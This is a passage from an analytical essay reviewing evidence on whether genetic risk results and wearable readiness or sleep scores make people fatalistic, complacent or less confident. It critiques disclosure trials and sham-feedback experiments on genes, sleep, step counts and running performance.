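Halmesvaara and colleagues conclude that worries about fatalism "remain unconfirmed". That is fair, but all four outcomes they report are behaviours, so the trial is only indirect evidence about fatalism. They also divided people by overall risk, so a healthy 35-year-old with an alarming polygenic score could still count as low-risk, though she has perhaps the most reason to think her genes will make her ill whatever she does. Halmesvaara and colleagues note that hardly anyone has studied people whose genetic and ordinary risks conflict.

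There is better evidence of complacency in research on obesity. *Are There Any Effective Behavior Change Strategies for Communicating Genetic Risk*, a 2026 review by Szczuka, Krzywicka and colleagues, examined 23 papers on 18 interventions. Genetic information without counselling did little for weight, diet or exercise, and it was sometimes counterproductive among people who learned their risk was low. The interventions had nearly 8,000 participants, according to Science in Poland's *‘Good genes’ can make people eat worse, Polish study finds*, which also reports the researchers' explanation that a low-risk result can create a false sense of security.

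The review summarizes its trials in words without pooling their results, so it gives no average size for this effect, and "sometimes" may mean a small minority of trials. When the effect does occur, it is a kind of passivity but not necessarily fatalism, because in the effort model, people at low risk can put in less effort while still believing that exercise works.

The main evidence that bad news motivates people comes from a 2018 meta-analysis by Frieser, Wilson and Vrieze. Carriers of risk variants reported more healthy behaviour than non-carriers (*g* = 0.36, where *g* is nearly the same as *d*). This effect is larger than almost any in the disclosure trials, and Halmesvaara and colleagues cite it as preliminary, non-randomised support for genetic scores.

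The finding is evidence against widespread fatalism, since carriers who had given up ought to report less healthy behaviour than non-carriers. But it doesn't show that the carriers improved. The gap of 0.36 could also have arisen if carriers didn't change their behaviour while non-carriers became complacent, as Szczuka and colleagues describe. The behaviour was also self-reported, and people who have just learned that they carry a risky gene may be keen to report that they are acting on it. When Hollands and colleagues compared carriers with non-carriers among the informed participants in their trials, only one of six analyses found a significant difference. Carriers had somewhat higher odds of quitting smoking (odds ratio 1.26), but the interval, from 0.81 to 1.97, is compatible with a modest effect in either direction.

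### Information and support

Szczuka and colleagues found better results when people received personalized counselling along with their genetic risk information. Counsellors helped them solve practical problems, monitor their own behaviour and change their surroundings. The significant benefits appeared among people at high genetic risk. The most promising programmes spread the genetic information over several sessions and added techniques such as cues and rewards. Science in Poland mentions programmes lasting 12 months.

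When counselling included genetic information, the benefit seems to have come mostly from the counselling, which might have helped as much without the DNA test. People who received both did better than people on a waiting list and people whose counselling was not personalized, but in both comparisons they also got better counselling. They did no better than people who received equally personalized counselling without the genetic information.

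Hollands and colleagues had earlier found something similar when they pooled two well-conducted trials, one offering overweight adults a 12-week diabetes prevention programme and the other encouraging people to attend bowel cancer screening. People who received genetic results were neither more nor less likely to attend than those who did not (−0.04, interval −0.20 to 0.11), so the results don't seem to have persuaded many people that prevention was pointless.

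Adding support to a risk score does not always help people lower their risk. The Italian trial in *Polygenic Risk Scores and Digital Health Technologies in Cardiovascular Prevention* (2026) assigned 1,019 adults at raised risk of cardiovascular disease to usual care, a polygenic score, digital health technologies, or both. In preliminary results, none of the additions had significantly lowered participants' estimated ten-year risk after six or 12 months. Participants saw their own cardiovascular risk as low but said they were motivated to prevent disease, so lack of motivation was apparently not the main obstacle.

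This suggests that a score that comes with a year of help would affect Dana differently from one sent by post mainly because of the help. A counsellor who helps her plan when to walk and what to do when it rains raises her self-efficacy and makes exercise easier, whereas a risk estimate alone does neither.

### The Alzheimer's gene

The clearest signs of reduced control come from research on APOE, a gene that affects the risk of Alzheimer's disease. People with one copy of its ε4 variant are about three times as likely to develop mild cognitive impairment or dementia, and people with two copies about six times. In *Effect of Knowledge of APOE Genotype on Subjective and Objective Memory Performance* (Lineweaver, Bondi and colleagues, 2014), 144 healthy older adults took memory tests and rated their own memories. About half knew their APOE result, usually from a counselling session some months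 earlier. Carriers who knew their result rated their memory capacity lower than carriers who did not (*d* = 0.58). They also recalled fewer details of two short stories straight after hearing them, on average about 23 of 50 compared with 32. The tester didn't know who carried the variant or who had learned their result.

The gap of nine details is very large (*d* = 1.11), and some of it may not come from knowing the result. Lineweaver and colleagues did not assign people to the groups at random, and the uninformed group included 15 people who had chosen not to hear their results. The uninformed carriers also look like an unusually strong group, which would make the informed carriers look worse than they were. They rated their memories higher than uninformed non-carriers did on two scales and recalled slightly more of the stories, though the difference in recall could easily be chance. Knowing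 the result made no difference when participants had to redraw a complicated figure from memory.

In *APOE Genotype Knowledge and Its Impact on Cognitive Beliefs and Performance*, Barber, Menon and colleagues (2025) asked 195 people aged 63 to 79 more directly about control. Carriers who knew their result agreed less with statements such as "If I work at it, I can improve my memory", averaging 4.17 on a six-point scale against 4.41 for carriers who did not know (*d* = −0.38). These statements come close to measuring response efficacy, the belief that matters most in the effort model. Carriers who knew their result also felt less able to control their attention, by about the same margin. About 90% of the informed participants had known their result for at least three years, so if knowing it caused the difference, the effect is lasting.

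However, the informed carriers did not differ significantly from the uninformed carriers in how inevitable they thought memory loss in old age was, which is the belief closest to fatalism. They also did not do reliably worse on the memory tests, even though Barber and colleagues had told everyone that the study was about APOE and mental performance in order to bring out any harmful effect. On one test, repeating digits backwards, informed carriers did worse than uninformed ones if the test came early in the session and better if it came late. This may reflect nerves that wore off, but the result came from an exploratory analysis and may not replicate.

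These groups were not random either, because Barber and colleagues deliberately recruited people who had learned their genotype while applying to join Alzheimer's prevention trials. Those people may already have differed from the others in their beliefs about memory. Still, two studies with different questionnaires have now found that carriers who know their result have a lower opinion of their own mental abilities. In interviews by Largent and colleagues, which Barber and colleagues summarize, 46% of carriers said they had become more alert to memory lapses and connected them with Alzheimer's disease. Non-carriers often worried less about forgetting things.

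People who learn that they carry a risk variant may still do more to reduce their risk. Hollands and colleagues reviewed a trial in which 162 relatives of Alzheimer's patients received a risk estimate either with or without their APOE result. A year later, the odds of reporting having taken medicines or vitamins to reduce their risk were 2.61 times as high among carriers who knew their result as among non-carriers (interval 1.09 to 6.23). The other five comparisons of carriers with non-carriers found no significant difference. Carriers may therefore doubt that mental effort helps but still take more pills, although the two findings come from different people.

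*Explaining behavior change after genetic testing* (Fanshawe, Prevost and colleagues, 2008) raises a further difficulty with that trial. Carriers learned that they had the gene and also received a higher numerical risk, and the two are so closely linked that it is hard to tell which one people responded to. Genetic essentialism is a claim about the gene, so the trial can't easily confirm or refute it. To test it, researchers would need to give people the same number with and without a genetic explanation, which is much easier with invented results than with real ones.

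### Who agrees to find out

All of this evidence comes from people who were willing to learn their risk, or at least to join a study that might tell them. *Study Profile of the Iwate PGS Assessment and Risk Communication (PARC) Study* describes a Japanese trial on stroke risk in which researchers approached 3,599 workers at health check-ups and recruited the 58% who wished to know their score. In the Fenland trial, about half of those invited took part. People who expect bad news and feel they could do nothing about it have good reason to stay away, so the trials may be missing the people most prone to fatalism. The results probably apply quite well to customers of testing companies, who also choose to find out, but it is less certain that they would hold if a health service routinely gave everyone a score.

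*The psychosocial impact of receiving a polygenic risk score* (Hogben, Hainsworth and colleagues, 2026) describes interviews with 18 volunteers who had received a polygenic score for prostate cancer, 14 of whom were in the highest-risk tenth. A few were shocked at first, but most remembered little emotional effect, and the men did not think the score had changed how they looked after their health. One said that "there are some fragile people these days but I'm not one of them". All of them had joined partly in the hope of being screened. Those at high risk were offered a blood test, an MRI scan and a biopsy, which may be why bad news rarely led to resignation.

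Trials also lose participants. About 62% of those in the Finnish trial did not return the survey on health behaviour. People at high risk of heart disease made up 21.6% of those randomized but only 15.2% of those who replied. Older people, who are at higher risk, also dropped out more often, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that bad results drove people away. Either way, the trial has less information about the people for whom fatalism is the greatest concern.

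Follow-up in the Fenland and Finnish trials lasted less than three months on average. Godino and colleagues argue that a long-term effect is unlikely if there is no short-term one. That seems reasonable for motivation, which usually fades, but it is less obviously true of fatalism, which might appear only when something seems to confirm the prediction, such as when an APOE carrier forgets a name or Dana gets a raised blood sugar reading.

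Self-report could also hide fatalism. Participants in these trials know whether they have received a score, and those who have may feel they should act on it. If they exaggerate how much they exercise, a real drop in activity could look like no change. The Fenland trial measured activity with monitors instead, and its participants were no less active after learning their genetic risk.

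## What happens when people are given invented genetic results?

Sham-feedback experiments give people invented genetic results, so they can assign results at random, which disclosure trials cannot do. In *Learning one's genetic risk changes physiology independent of actual genetic risk*, Turnwald, Goyer and colleagues (2019) used invented results to test whether people who believe they have a genetic disadvantage start to show one.

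### Running and eating after an invented result

The volunteers were healthy adults, about 25 years old on average, who had answered a flyer about personalized diet and exercise programmes. They gave saliva samples, which a Stanford laboratory tested for variants of two genes. The researchers presented one, CREB1, as a gene for aerobic fitness, and the other, FTO, as a gene for feeling full after meals. They gave each person a "high-risk" or "protective" result at random, so about half the people with any given genotype received each result.

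In experiment 1, 116 people warmed up, then ran on a treadmill at a fixed speed until they could not go on. The slope got steeper every two minutes, and they rated their exertion as they ran. A week later they came back to repeat the run and receive their data. Before running, each opened an envelope containing what the experimenter called their most important genetic result. People with the high-risk result read that they were 70% more likely to develop obesity, heart disease and diabetes, that their gene put them at a disadvantage in aerobic exercise, and that they might gain less from it than most people. People with the protective result read the reverse. After ten minutes with the report and a leaflet about the gene, they rated how much control they felt, then ran again at the same speed and slopes.

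People given the high-risk result felt less control over their exercise capacity than those given the protective one (*d* = 0.63). The high-risk group also ran for 22 seconds less than they had the week before. Their first test had lasted about 16 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 2.3 minutes, so the drop was roughly 2%, or 0.16 standard deviations. The two effects aren't strictly comparable, because the first is a difference between groups and the second is a change within one group, but the invented result seems to have affected people's sense of control more than their running.

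Some of the lost time may be due to a nocebo effect rather than a decision to give up. Turnwald and colleagues found that breathing and perceived exertion also shifted in line with the result, although the speed and slopes were the same as before. The experimenter may have contributed too. When a runner first signalled to stop, he urged them to carry on for as long as they could, and by the second session he could see which result they had been given. If he encouraged "high-risk" runners a little less warmly, that alone might have made them stop a few seconds sooner.

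Bad news shortened a run in Experiment 1, but Experiment 2 required no exertion, so giving up cannot explain its results. After an overnight fast, 107 people drank a 480-calorie shake and gave blood samples before and after it. They repeated this a week later, just after reading that their FTO gene gave them either persistent hunger after meals or lasting fullness. People told they were at high risk felt less control over satiety than those told they were protected (*d* = 0.47). Among those who believed they were protected, the shake raised GLP-1, a gut hormone that signals fullness, more than it had the first time.

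Because the researchers knew everyone's real genotype, they could compare the effect of having a variant with the effect of believing one had it. They measured the effect of the real variants by comparing people with different genotypes in the first session, before anyone had a result. They measured the effect of belief by the change from the first session to the second. Belief sometimes had the larger effect, though a single common variant usually makes very little difference to anything as complicated as fitness or appetite. The comparison is also uneven, because the change between sessions includes anything else that differed the second time, such as boredom with the treadmill, and no group repeated the run without receiving a result.

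The volunteers in Turnwald and colleagues' study believed their results for about an hour, until the researchers revealed the deception. The researchers raise the possibility that telling people their genetic risk can alter their actual risk, but this goes well beyond what they observed. To become obese because of a result, people would have to keep exercising less or feeling hungrier for years.

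The lack of an uninformed group is an even bigger problem for the control ratings. People gave them only after reading their results, so their ratings can only be compared with those of people who had the opposite result. Bad news may have lowered felt control, or good news may have raised it. Since everyone in experiment 1 read that CREB1 "determines an individual's ability to benefit from aerobic exercise", it is also quite possible that both groups felt less control than before and the high-risk group lost more. The researchers used these ratings partly to check that people had taken in their results. Someone who reports little control a few minutes after reading the sentence about CREB1 may mainly be showing that she understood it.

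In the effort model, the high-risk report changed more than p0. A reader learned that she was more likely to fall ill and that exercise would help her less, so the gap between p0 and p1 could shrink even if she reasoned perfectly. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people believe official-looking reports than that they infer from their genes that effort is futile. Turnwald and colleagues also asked about exercise self-efficacy and about intentions to exercise more and eat better. We would learn more about passivity from those answers than from the 22-second treadmill result, but the researchers reserved them for a later paper.

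### Depression risk and confidence in coping

In *Blue Genes?*, Lebowitz and Ahn (2018) studied people with depressive symptoms. They gave each participant mouthwash and a strip of paper to hold to the tongue. The strip changed colour in the same way for everyone, as Yale Scientific's *Know Too Much?* explains, but the researchers assigned its meaning at random. They told some participants that they had a gene that made them susceptible to depression, and others that they did not. They told a third group that they had the gene, then showed them a short video explaining that genes alone do not cause depression, because experiences, surroundings and interactions between many genes also matter. Everyone then completed a questionnaire about how well they expected to control their negative moods.

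People who believed they had the gene were less confident than people who believed they did not. *Genetic testing for susceptibility to major depressive disorder*, a review of research on depression tests (Kaya, Savitskaya and Bloom, 2025), gives the statistic as *t*(110) = 2.16, which means a *d* of about 0.4 if the groups were equal in size. The outcome is close to self-efficacy, and losing it could plausibly hinder recovery. Ahn told Yale Scientific that "We basically created depression in three minutes", but this overstates the finding, because the questionnaire measured what people expected of themselves, not whether they were depressed.

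Lebowitz and Ahn report that the video fully offset the loss, and it may have done more. Kaya and colleagues give *t*(105) = 4.67 for the video, which corresponds to a *d* of about 0.9 if it compares the two groups who believed they had the gene. That is over twice the size of the loss, so the people who watched the video should have ended up more confident than those who thought they lacked the gene, though Yale Scientific reports that they were less confident. If the video's effect was that large, the video probably taught people something encouraging about depression that would have helped them without any test. In separate research by Lebowitz and Ahn, similar education still had some benefit after six weeks.

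Hathaway (2017), in *The downside of knowing too much about our genes*, describes a related experiment in which Lebowitz and Ahn gave people invented genetic results for depression and then asked about their past symptoms. Those who believed they had the gene scored 13.91 on a standard depression questionnaire covering the previous two weeks, against 11.09 for those who believed they did not, according to Kaya and colleagues. The invented result could not change the previous two weeks, so it must have changed how people remembered or described them. People given an invented result about high blood pressure reported fewer symptoms than those given the depression result, so bad news in general does not explain the effect. An educational video about the role of genes did not remove the difference. Reinterpreting a few low days as symptoms also gives a person what looks like evidence that the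 prediction is coming true.

A preregistered trial, meaning one whose researchers recorded their plans in advance, found no such effects. In *Genetic Feedback for Depression*, Schroder, Lamontagne and colleagues (2021) gave 48 people with depression invented feedback that they did or did not have a genetic predisposition to it. The feedback had no significant effect on brain activity related to cognitive control or on what people expected from treatment. But with about 24 people in each group, an effect as large as the one in *Blue Genes?* would reach significance only a little more than a quarter of the time. The registry entry, Mass General Brigham's *Electrophysiological correlates of cognition in depression*, lists the trial as "Terminated", which normally means that it stopped early. The trial would probably have detected a large effect, so it provides some evidence against a dramatic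 loss of hope, but it can't rule out the moderate loss of confidence that Lebowitz and Ahn found.

Kaya and colleagues found similarly mixed results in the rest of the literature. Some patients felt less ashamed once they saw their depression as partly genetic, and others concluded that nothing could prevent it. Much of this evidence comes from people's predictions about themselves. In one survey of the general population, 85.7% said that a high-risk result would motivate them to seek psychological help, while 46.6% said that knowing about a high risk would help bring on a mental illness. The second figure is nearly half, though Kaya and colleagues treat it as reassuringly low. They point out that people may not behave as they say they would.

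The review includes a study of real genetic results that now seem almost as uninformative as invented ones. Participants could learn which version of a serotonin-related gene they had. Scientists then believed that people with two short copies were more prone to depression after stressful events, but larger studies have since found no support for that idea. Two thirds of the participants asked for their result, and none of them regretted it. Yet people with two short copies reported more distress and a higher lifetime risk than the others, both two weeks and three months later. If the gene has no effect, the most likely cause is what people believed about it. However, the review's summary lists a difference at baseline, so part of the gap may have existed before people received their results.

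This suggests that a worrying genetic result can affect people for much longer than an hour, though it need not make them ill. 23andMe researchers followed more than 900 people for up to six months after they viewed a real polygenic score for depression, and found no rise in depression or anxiety (Berns, Dhamija and colleagues, 2025, *Viewing direct-to-consumer genetic test results for depression risk is psychologically well tolerated*). The company sells genetic tests, and its customers may be unusually comfortable with them.

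### Reassurance about obesity and warnings about alcohol

Few of these experiments have a comparison group that gets no result, but Ahn and Lebowitz (2018) included one in *An experiment assessing effects of personalized feedback about genetic susceptibility to obesity*. The other participants took a saliva test and were randomly told that they were very likely or very unlikely to carry genes that promote obesity. Those told they were very unlikely to carry the genes rated healthy eating and exercise as less effective than either of the other groups did. They were also more likely to pick unhealthy food when choosing a meal from a menu.

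Ahn and Lebowitz call this a "genetic invincibility effect". It resembles the complacency that Szczuka and colleagues found in some trials of real obesity results, and here the comparison with uninformed people shows that good news caused it. It is harder to tell whether people were making a mistake. As in the effort model, someone at low risk has less to gain from diet, and might express this by rating it as less effective. But a person who treats a reassuring obesity result as permission to neglect diet and exercise altogether has misunderstood it, because they have other benefits that the result doesn't measure. People also chose meals only on paper, which may not match what they would eat.

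The people who believed they were predisposed to obesity thought diet and exercise were more effective than the reassured group did, which is the opposite of what fatalism would produce. This result can be reconciled with Turnwald's findings because the two experiments gave people different kinds of bad news. Turnwald's runners read that exercise would benefit them less, whereas Ahn and Lebowitz told people only about their chance of having genes that increase the risk of obesity. People who get a high-risk result can still believe that effort will help if the result doesn't imply that the remedy is less effective.

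Reassuring results can also affect how people view problems they already have. Ahn and Perricone (2023), in *Impacts of Learning One's Own Genetic Susceptibility to Mental Disorders*, warn that people who learn they are not predisposed to alcohol use disorder may play down the consequences of their current symptoms. They would be wrong to do so, because heavy drinking is harmful whatever its cause.

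In one of the earliest sham-feedback experiments on genes, *The effects of learning about one's own genetic susceptibility to alcoholism*, Dar-Nimrod and colleagues (2012) led participants to believe that they had a gene associated with alcoholism. Their mood worsened and they felt less personal control over their drinking. They did not change how much they intended to drink in the near future, but they were more likely to enrol in a workshop on responsible drinking when given the chance.

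This is probably the clearest case in the genetic research of felt control and behaviour moving in opposite directions. The genetic result would have seemed to make people more passive if they had only answered a questionnaire, but they were readier to do something about their drinking. This makes sense, because someone who has begun to doubt her own restraint has more reason to attend a workshop. The finding also fits Witte's account of fear, since participants received a threat and a manageable remedy in the same session. Signing up is a small step, though, and is weak evidence that anyone drank less.

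### Why real results seem to have less effect

The disclosure trials found almost no average change in behaviour, while most of the sham experiments found effects of some kind. This is partly because the disclosure trials mainly measured behaviour and the sham experiments mainly measured beliefs. When sham experiments did measure behaviour, people given bad news ran for less long and showed more interest in a workshop, while people given good news made less healthy menu choices. Only the shorter runs resemble giving up, and that effect was small.

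The choice of comparison group widens the gap further. Suppose, using made-up figures, that a high-risk result lowers felt control by 0.3 standard deviations, a reassuring result raises it by the same amount, and half of the people tested receive each. The same reactions can then produce very different findings, depending on which groups are compared.

| Groups compared | Difference in felt control |
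|---|---|
| People with a high-risk result and people with a reassuring one | 0.6 |
| People with a high-risk result and people with no result | 0.3 |
| Everyone with a result and people with no result | 0 |

Turnwald's experiments and *Blue Genes?* made the first comparison, and most disclosure trials make the last. Barber and colleagues came closest to the middle one by comparing APOE carriers who knew their result with carriers who did not. The difference in perceived control over memory was about as large as the loss of confidence in *Blue Genes?*, so real and invented bad news may have similar effects, at least on beliefs. The Fenland diabetes trial is harder to reconcile with this, because people given a genetic estimate reported slightly but not significantly less control, even though most of them had received good news.

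Sham experiments measure people within the hour and disclosure trials wait weeks or months, but timing can't fully explain their different results. The small drop in the Fenland trial appeared in ratings people gave right after reading their results, while the larger gap among Barber's carriers appeared years after most of them had learned theirs. Timing may matter more for behaviour. Someone can act on a discouraging thought for one afternoon and then return to her usual habits, and measuring her activity eight weeks later won't reveal the change.

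The contents of the message probably matter more than the timing. Turnwald's volunteers read about one gene with a powerful effect, and APOE is such a gene. The Fenland estimates combined many variants and came with encouraging advice. *Blue Genes?* offers the best evidence for this. Lebowitz and Ahn gave two groups the same invented result but showed only one of them the video, and the loss of confidence disappeared in that group. The severity of the result also matters. Rutgers' *Genetic Risk Information May Help People Avoid Alcohol Addiction* describes a trial in which 325 students considered how they would react to low, medium and high genetic risks of alcohol problems. Their distress rose with the level of risk, according to the abstract reproduced by Neuroscience News.

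Meisel, Beeken and colleagues (2014), in *Genetic Susceptibility Testing and Readiness to Control Weight*, studied real results for FTO, the gene in Turnwald's second experiment. They gave university students advice on avoiding weight gain, with or without their FTO result. Students who received a higher-risk result were readier to control their weight than students who received only the advice. In Turnwald's experiment, by contrast, people felt less control after reading that the gene caused chronic overeating. The two studies measured different things, though, and only 279 of the 1,016 students completed Meisel's trial. Those who did may have been the most interested in their weight.

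Neither Turnwald's experiments nor *Blue Genes?* included people who were told they had the same risk without a genetic explanation, so we can't tell whether the word "genetic" does any harm by itself. The loss of felt control in both may come from bad news of any kind, or from the claim that the gene is powerful, and genetic essentialism may have added nothing.

Salience could also help explain why the treadmill runners did worse. They read that they were bad at aerobic exercise and had to do some a few minutes later. Dana, by contrast, might receive her diabetes score on a Monday and not be thinking about it when she goes for a run on Thursday. But Barber's informed carriers did not do reliably worse on memory tests after a reminder, so reminders don't always impair performance. Perhaps the runners were more susceptible because they decided for themselves when to stop.

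Small samples and selective publication have probably exaggerated the measured effects of invented genetic results. With about 55 people in each group, a difference has to reach roughly *d* = 0.37 to be statistically significant, so studies that find smaller effects may never be published. The loss of confidence in *Blue Genes?* was about 0.4, barely above that threshold, and such estimates tend to shrink in larger replications. Three of the positive experiments also come from the same two researchers. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the gap in control among Turnwald's runners, which was 0.63. If the groups were about equal in size, a gap that large would arise by chance only about once in a thousand experiments. That effect is probably real, but it came from telling people for an hour that one gene largely determines what exercise can do for them, and few people who take a genetic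 test will read anything so stark.

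## Do wearable scores change how people feel and perform?

Dana's watch gives her a new readiness score every morning, whereas a genetic result usually arrives once. She can also compare the score with how her body feels, such as whether her legs are heavy, which she can't do with her risk of diabetes. If the score changes how she feels, it could influence her training many times a year.

### What goes into a readiness score

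Most readiness and recovery scores rely heavily on heart rate variability, the slight variation in the time between heartbeats. A light sensor on the skin detects each pulse. The usual formula takes the differences between successive intervals, squares them, averages the squares and takes the square root. If four intervals last 1,000, 1,040, 990 and 1,030 milliseconds, the differences are 40, −50 and 40, and the result is about 44 milliseconds. Zucker (2026) explains in *Can Your Fitness Tracker Actually Predict an Injury?* that a figure above a person's own baseline generally indicates good recovery, and one below it indicates stress. The software combines this figure with others, such as resting heart rate, sleep and recent activity, into a single score, typically out of 100.

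In 2025, researchers examined 14 wearable scores from ten manufacturers. Twelve used heart rate variability and ten used sleep duration. None of the manufacturers had published its exact formula, and few offered evidence that the final score was accurate. Scores with similar names also differ in their inputs and in how they label the same number.

| Score | Main ingredients | When the device samples heart rate variability | Label for a score of 48 |
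|---|---|---|---|
| Fitbit Daily Readiness | Heart rate variability, resting heart rate, sleep | Longest sleep of more than three hours | Moderate |
| Garmin Training Readiness | The same, plus training load and stress | Whole night | Low |
| Oura Readiness | The same as Fitbit, plus body temperature and activity | Whole night | Pay attention |
| WHOOP Recovery | The same as Fitbit, plus breathing rate | Mainly the last period of deep sleep | Yellow |

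Some of the arithmetic is questionable too. Poor sleep usually lowers heart rate variability, so a formula that deducts points for both penalizes Dana twice for the same night. The 2025 evaluation also criticizes deducting points for the previous day's hard exercise when the body's signals show it has already recovered.

Few studies have compared the finished scores with other measures. In a small study of elite swimmers, those with higher heart rate variability reported less stress (a correlation of −0.46), but WHOOP's recovery score was not significantly related to how stressed or recovered they felt. *Monitoring Sleep and Nightly Recovery with Wrist-Worn Wearables* found that people whose watches gave them more negative recovery notifications during a period of heavy training gained less fitness. The scores therefore probably carry some information about how people are coping with training,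 though Zucker reports that they do not predict injury in any straightforward way.

### Invented sleep scores and step counts

Sham feedback shows how a score affects people, regardless of its accuracy. Most of the experiments used sleep scores or step counts, which are feedback about the past, not predictions. But people may well treat a sleep score as a forecast of the day ahead.

*Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports* (Gavriloff et al., 2018) describes an experiment on 63 people with insomnia. Each wore a movement-tracking watch that gave them made-up feedback, at the time they usually got up, about their sleep efficiency, the share of time in bed spent asleep. The researchers randomly assigned 32 people to receive negative feedback and 31 to receive positive feedback. Participants reported their symptoms just before the feedback, at noon and at three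 o'clock, then came to the laboratory in the evening for more ratings and computer tests.

By the evening, people who had received negative feedback felt less alert (*d* = 0.79) and sleepier (*d* = 0.55) than those who had received positive feedback. But the groups hardly differed in how quickly they responded to a signal on a vigilance test (*d* = 0.12).

The contrast is less certain than it appears from these figures. With about 30 people in each group, the margin of error around each effect is roughly half a standard deviation, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference in vigilance. The study also had no group without feedback, and some of the evening gap may reflect a boost from positive feedback, since mood and alertness improved more in that group between getting up and noon.

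Healthy sleepers may be less affected by false scores. For *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal*, Robson, Ellis and Elder (2022) recruited 54 self-described good sleepers, who kept a sleep diary for a week. Everyone then received an email with a sleep score that an algorithm had supposedly calculated from the diary. Some received 92 out of 100, in green with a smiling face, and the others received 22, in red with an unhappy face. The poor score did not significantly increase mental restlessness at bedtime, either that night or a week later, and it made no significant difference to how long people reported sleeping.

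This pilot study had only 46 people in its final analysis, and a single emailed score is a poor substitute for a device that someone checks every morning. Robson and colleagues suggest that people might have trusted the score more if it had come from a sensor. The participants may not have been good sleepers, since they averaged 9.28 on a standard questionnaire on which scores above 5 usually indicate poor sleep. The result doesn't contradict Gavriloff's, because restlessness at bedtime and alertness during the day are different outcomes.

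In *Effects of Wearable Fitness Trackers and Activity Adequacy Mindsets*, Zahrt and colleagues (2023) gave Apple Watches to adults on the US West Coast and analysed data from 162 of them. The watch showed no step count for the first week. For the next four weeks, one group saw their true count, while the researchers deceived two others by showing one a count that was 40% too low and the other a count that was 40% too high. A fourth group saw their true count and also received training in how to think about their activity. Participants averaged about 7,000 steps a day, so those with the low count believed they were walking only about 4,200.

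People who saw the low count came to regard their activity as less adequate, while those who saw the true count came to regard theirs as more adequate. Compared with the true-count group, the low-count group also reported worse mental health, lower self-esteem and a less healthy diet, and their blood pressure and resting heart rate rose. Negative moods became slightly more frequent, though the difference was not quite significant (*p* = 0.07). Their average change in daily steps was zero (interval −546 to 545), though the low count might have spurred some people to catch up and led others to give up.

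Zahrt and colleagues planned the study as exploratory and did not adjust their significance tests for the number of outcomes. Leaving aside the belief about adequacy, the low-count group differed significantly from the true-count group on six of 17 outcomes, when chance alone would produce about one. Something probably did change, but the physical results are fragile. The differences in blood pressure and heart rate were barely significant (*p* = 0.048 and 0.049). Resting heart rate rose by 3.9 beats a minute in the group with the low count and by 3.55 in the group with the flattering one, so discouragement can't easily explain the rise. Average blood pressure rose slightly in every group except the one that saw only its true count, where it fell. The difference in blood pressure may be due more to a chance fall in that group than to any harm from the low count.

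The fourth group's training consisted of three short videos about how beliefs about one's activity can affect health, followed by a mental exercise. Participants recalled things they had done that week that took physical effort, such as housework, counted them as exercise and considered their benefits. They repeated a brief version every day. Compared with people who saw only their true count, they came to see their activity as more adequate, their positive moods held up better, and they reported less trouble with everyday tasks. They did not walk more. They reported slightly more exercise of other kinds, but the training had taught them to count housework, so it may have changed only what they reported.

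None of this is direct evidence about felt control. Someone can think she has walked too little without thinking that walking is useless or beyond her. In the effort model, she may even have more to gain by starting. But the two beliefs may be connected. In an earlier experiment by Zahrt and Crum, people who read less demanding exercise guidelines came to see their own activity as more adequate, which predicted greater self-efficacy a week later.

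### Forecasts before a run

A readiness score is a forecast that runners often see shortly before they set out. *Are Predictive Metrics by Wearables "Unproductive"?* (2026) tested this situation with 19 recreational runners, who each ran three 5-kilometre time trials. Before each run, a fake prototype appeared to analyse the runner's condition. It gave no result before one run, reported good recovery and readiness before another, and poor recovery and readiness before the third.

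The runners felt readier after the good report than after the poor one, marking their readiness at 76 and 67 millimetres along a line. Two kilometres into the run, they also rated their effort slightly lower with the good report (13.8 against 14.5 on a scale from 6 to 20). Afterwards, they rated their own performance higher with the good report (86 against 74), even though finishing times were similar across all three runs (*p* = 0.54).

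The reports may still have affected pacing. Runners covered the fourth kilometre in 337 seconds after the good report and 342 after the poor one. The difference was statistically significant, but the main results report a clear difference for only one of the five kilometres, and chance could have produced it. Nineteen runners are also too few to rule out a difference of several seconds in finishing time, which would be of little importance to Dana, though it might matter in a race.

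False information can improve cyclists' performance, but it does not do so reliably. In *Deception has no acute or residual effect on cycling time trial performance*, 20 cyclists raced against an avatar of their own earlier ride, which for one group was secretly made 2% faster. Both groups rode faster than they had alone, but the deceived riders improved no more than the others, felt worse and found the ride harder. In another experiment, riders finished a few seconds sooner when they saw an exaggerated version of their earlier performance than when they saw an accurate one.

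In most of these studies, a false score changed how people rated themselves more readily than how they performed. Similarly, in Turnwald's treadmill experiment, the invented genetic result affected people's sense of control more than their running time. One explanation is that people have only a vague sense of how alert or ready they are, so they use the score to help them answer. If a watch Dana trusts shows that she slept badly, for example, it is reasonable for her to think she is tired. People may also give the answers they think the researchers expect, which is easier to do on a rating scale than in a reaction-time test.

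However, the experiments did not test whether a poor readiness score makes people skip exercise, which is probably the main way it could make them passive. The 19 runners had already agreed to run a fixed 5 kilometres. Turnwald's runners could stop when they chose, and they stopped slightly sooner after bad news, but Dana can skip exercise altogether. In a survey of 210 runners, 47% regularly monitored their heart rate variability, but only 20% reported adjusting their training because of it. This suggests that most runners do not simply follow the number, though some may not realise it has influenced them.

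### Trusting the score over one's own body

Suppose Dana wakes up feeling well but skips her run because her watch gives her a score of 48. She may still believe that she can run and that running is good for her, so a questionnaire on self-efficacy or response efficacy would detect no change. But she has deferred to the watch on a decision she used to make herself, which is a form of passivity.

Whether this loss is worth worrying about depends largely on how good the score is. People rely on thermometers without feeling less in charge of their lives, and a good readiness score could increase Dana's actual control by warning her that she was training too hard. Her own impressions can be wrong too. John DeLucchi, a physical therapist whom Zucker interviewed, has treated patients who told him that nothing had changed in the weeks before an injury, although their data showed that something had.

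A thermometer has a known margin of error, but nobody outside the company can say how far off a score of 48 might be. DeLucchi's advice is to "listen to your body first" and then compare how you feel with the trend on the tracker. He thinks a disagreement between the two deserves attention, but the score alone doesn't. Someone who follows this advice uses the device to inform her judgement but still makes the decision herself.

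The advice works only if Dana's feelings are independent of the score, and Gavriloff's experiment suggests that they may not be. If she sees the 48 before asking herself how she feels, the score may cause some or all of the heaviness in her legs (a nocebo effect), and she will mistake that heaviness for independent evidence. Unless she asks herself first, she may follow the score while believing that she is following her body. This is perhaps a more serious loss of agency than openly deferring to the watch, because someone who knows she is deferring can decide to stop.

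But a score that conflicts with how people feel does not always lower their confidence. In a 2025 study of Dutch police officers, many participants struggled to interpret the stress scores from their wearables, and some felt stressed when the device indicated they weren't. Still, participants' self-efficacy, well-being and awareness of stress improved slightly (effects of 0.25 to 0.46). They did not necessarily change their behaviour, so they may have benefited mainly in how they felt.

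### Whether trackers make people more active

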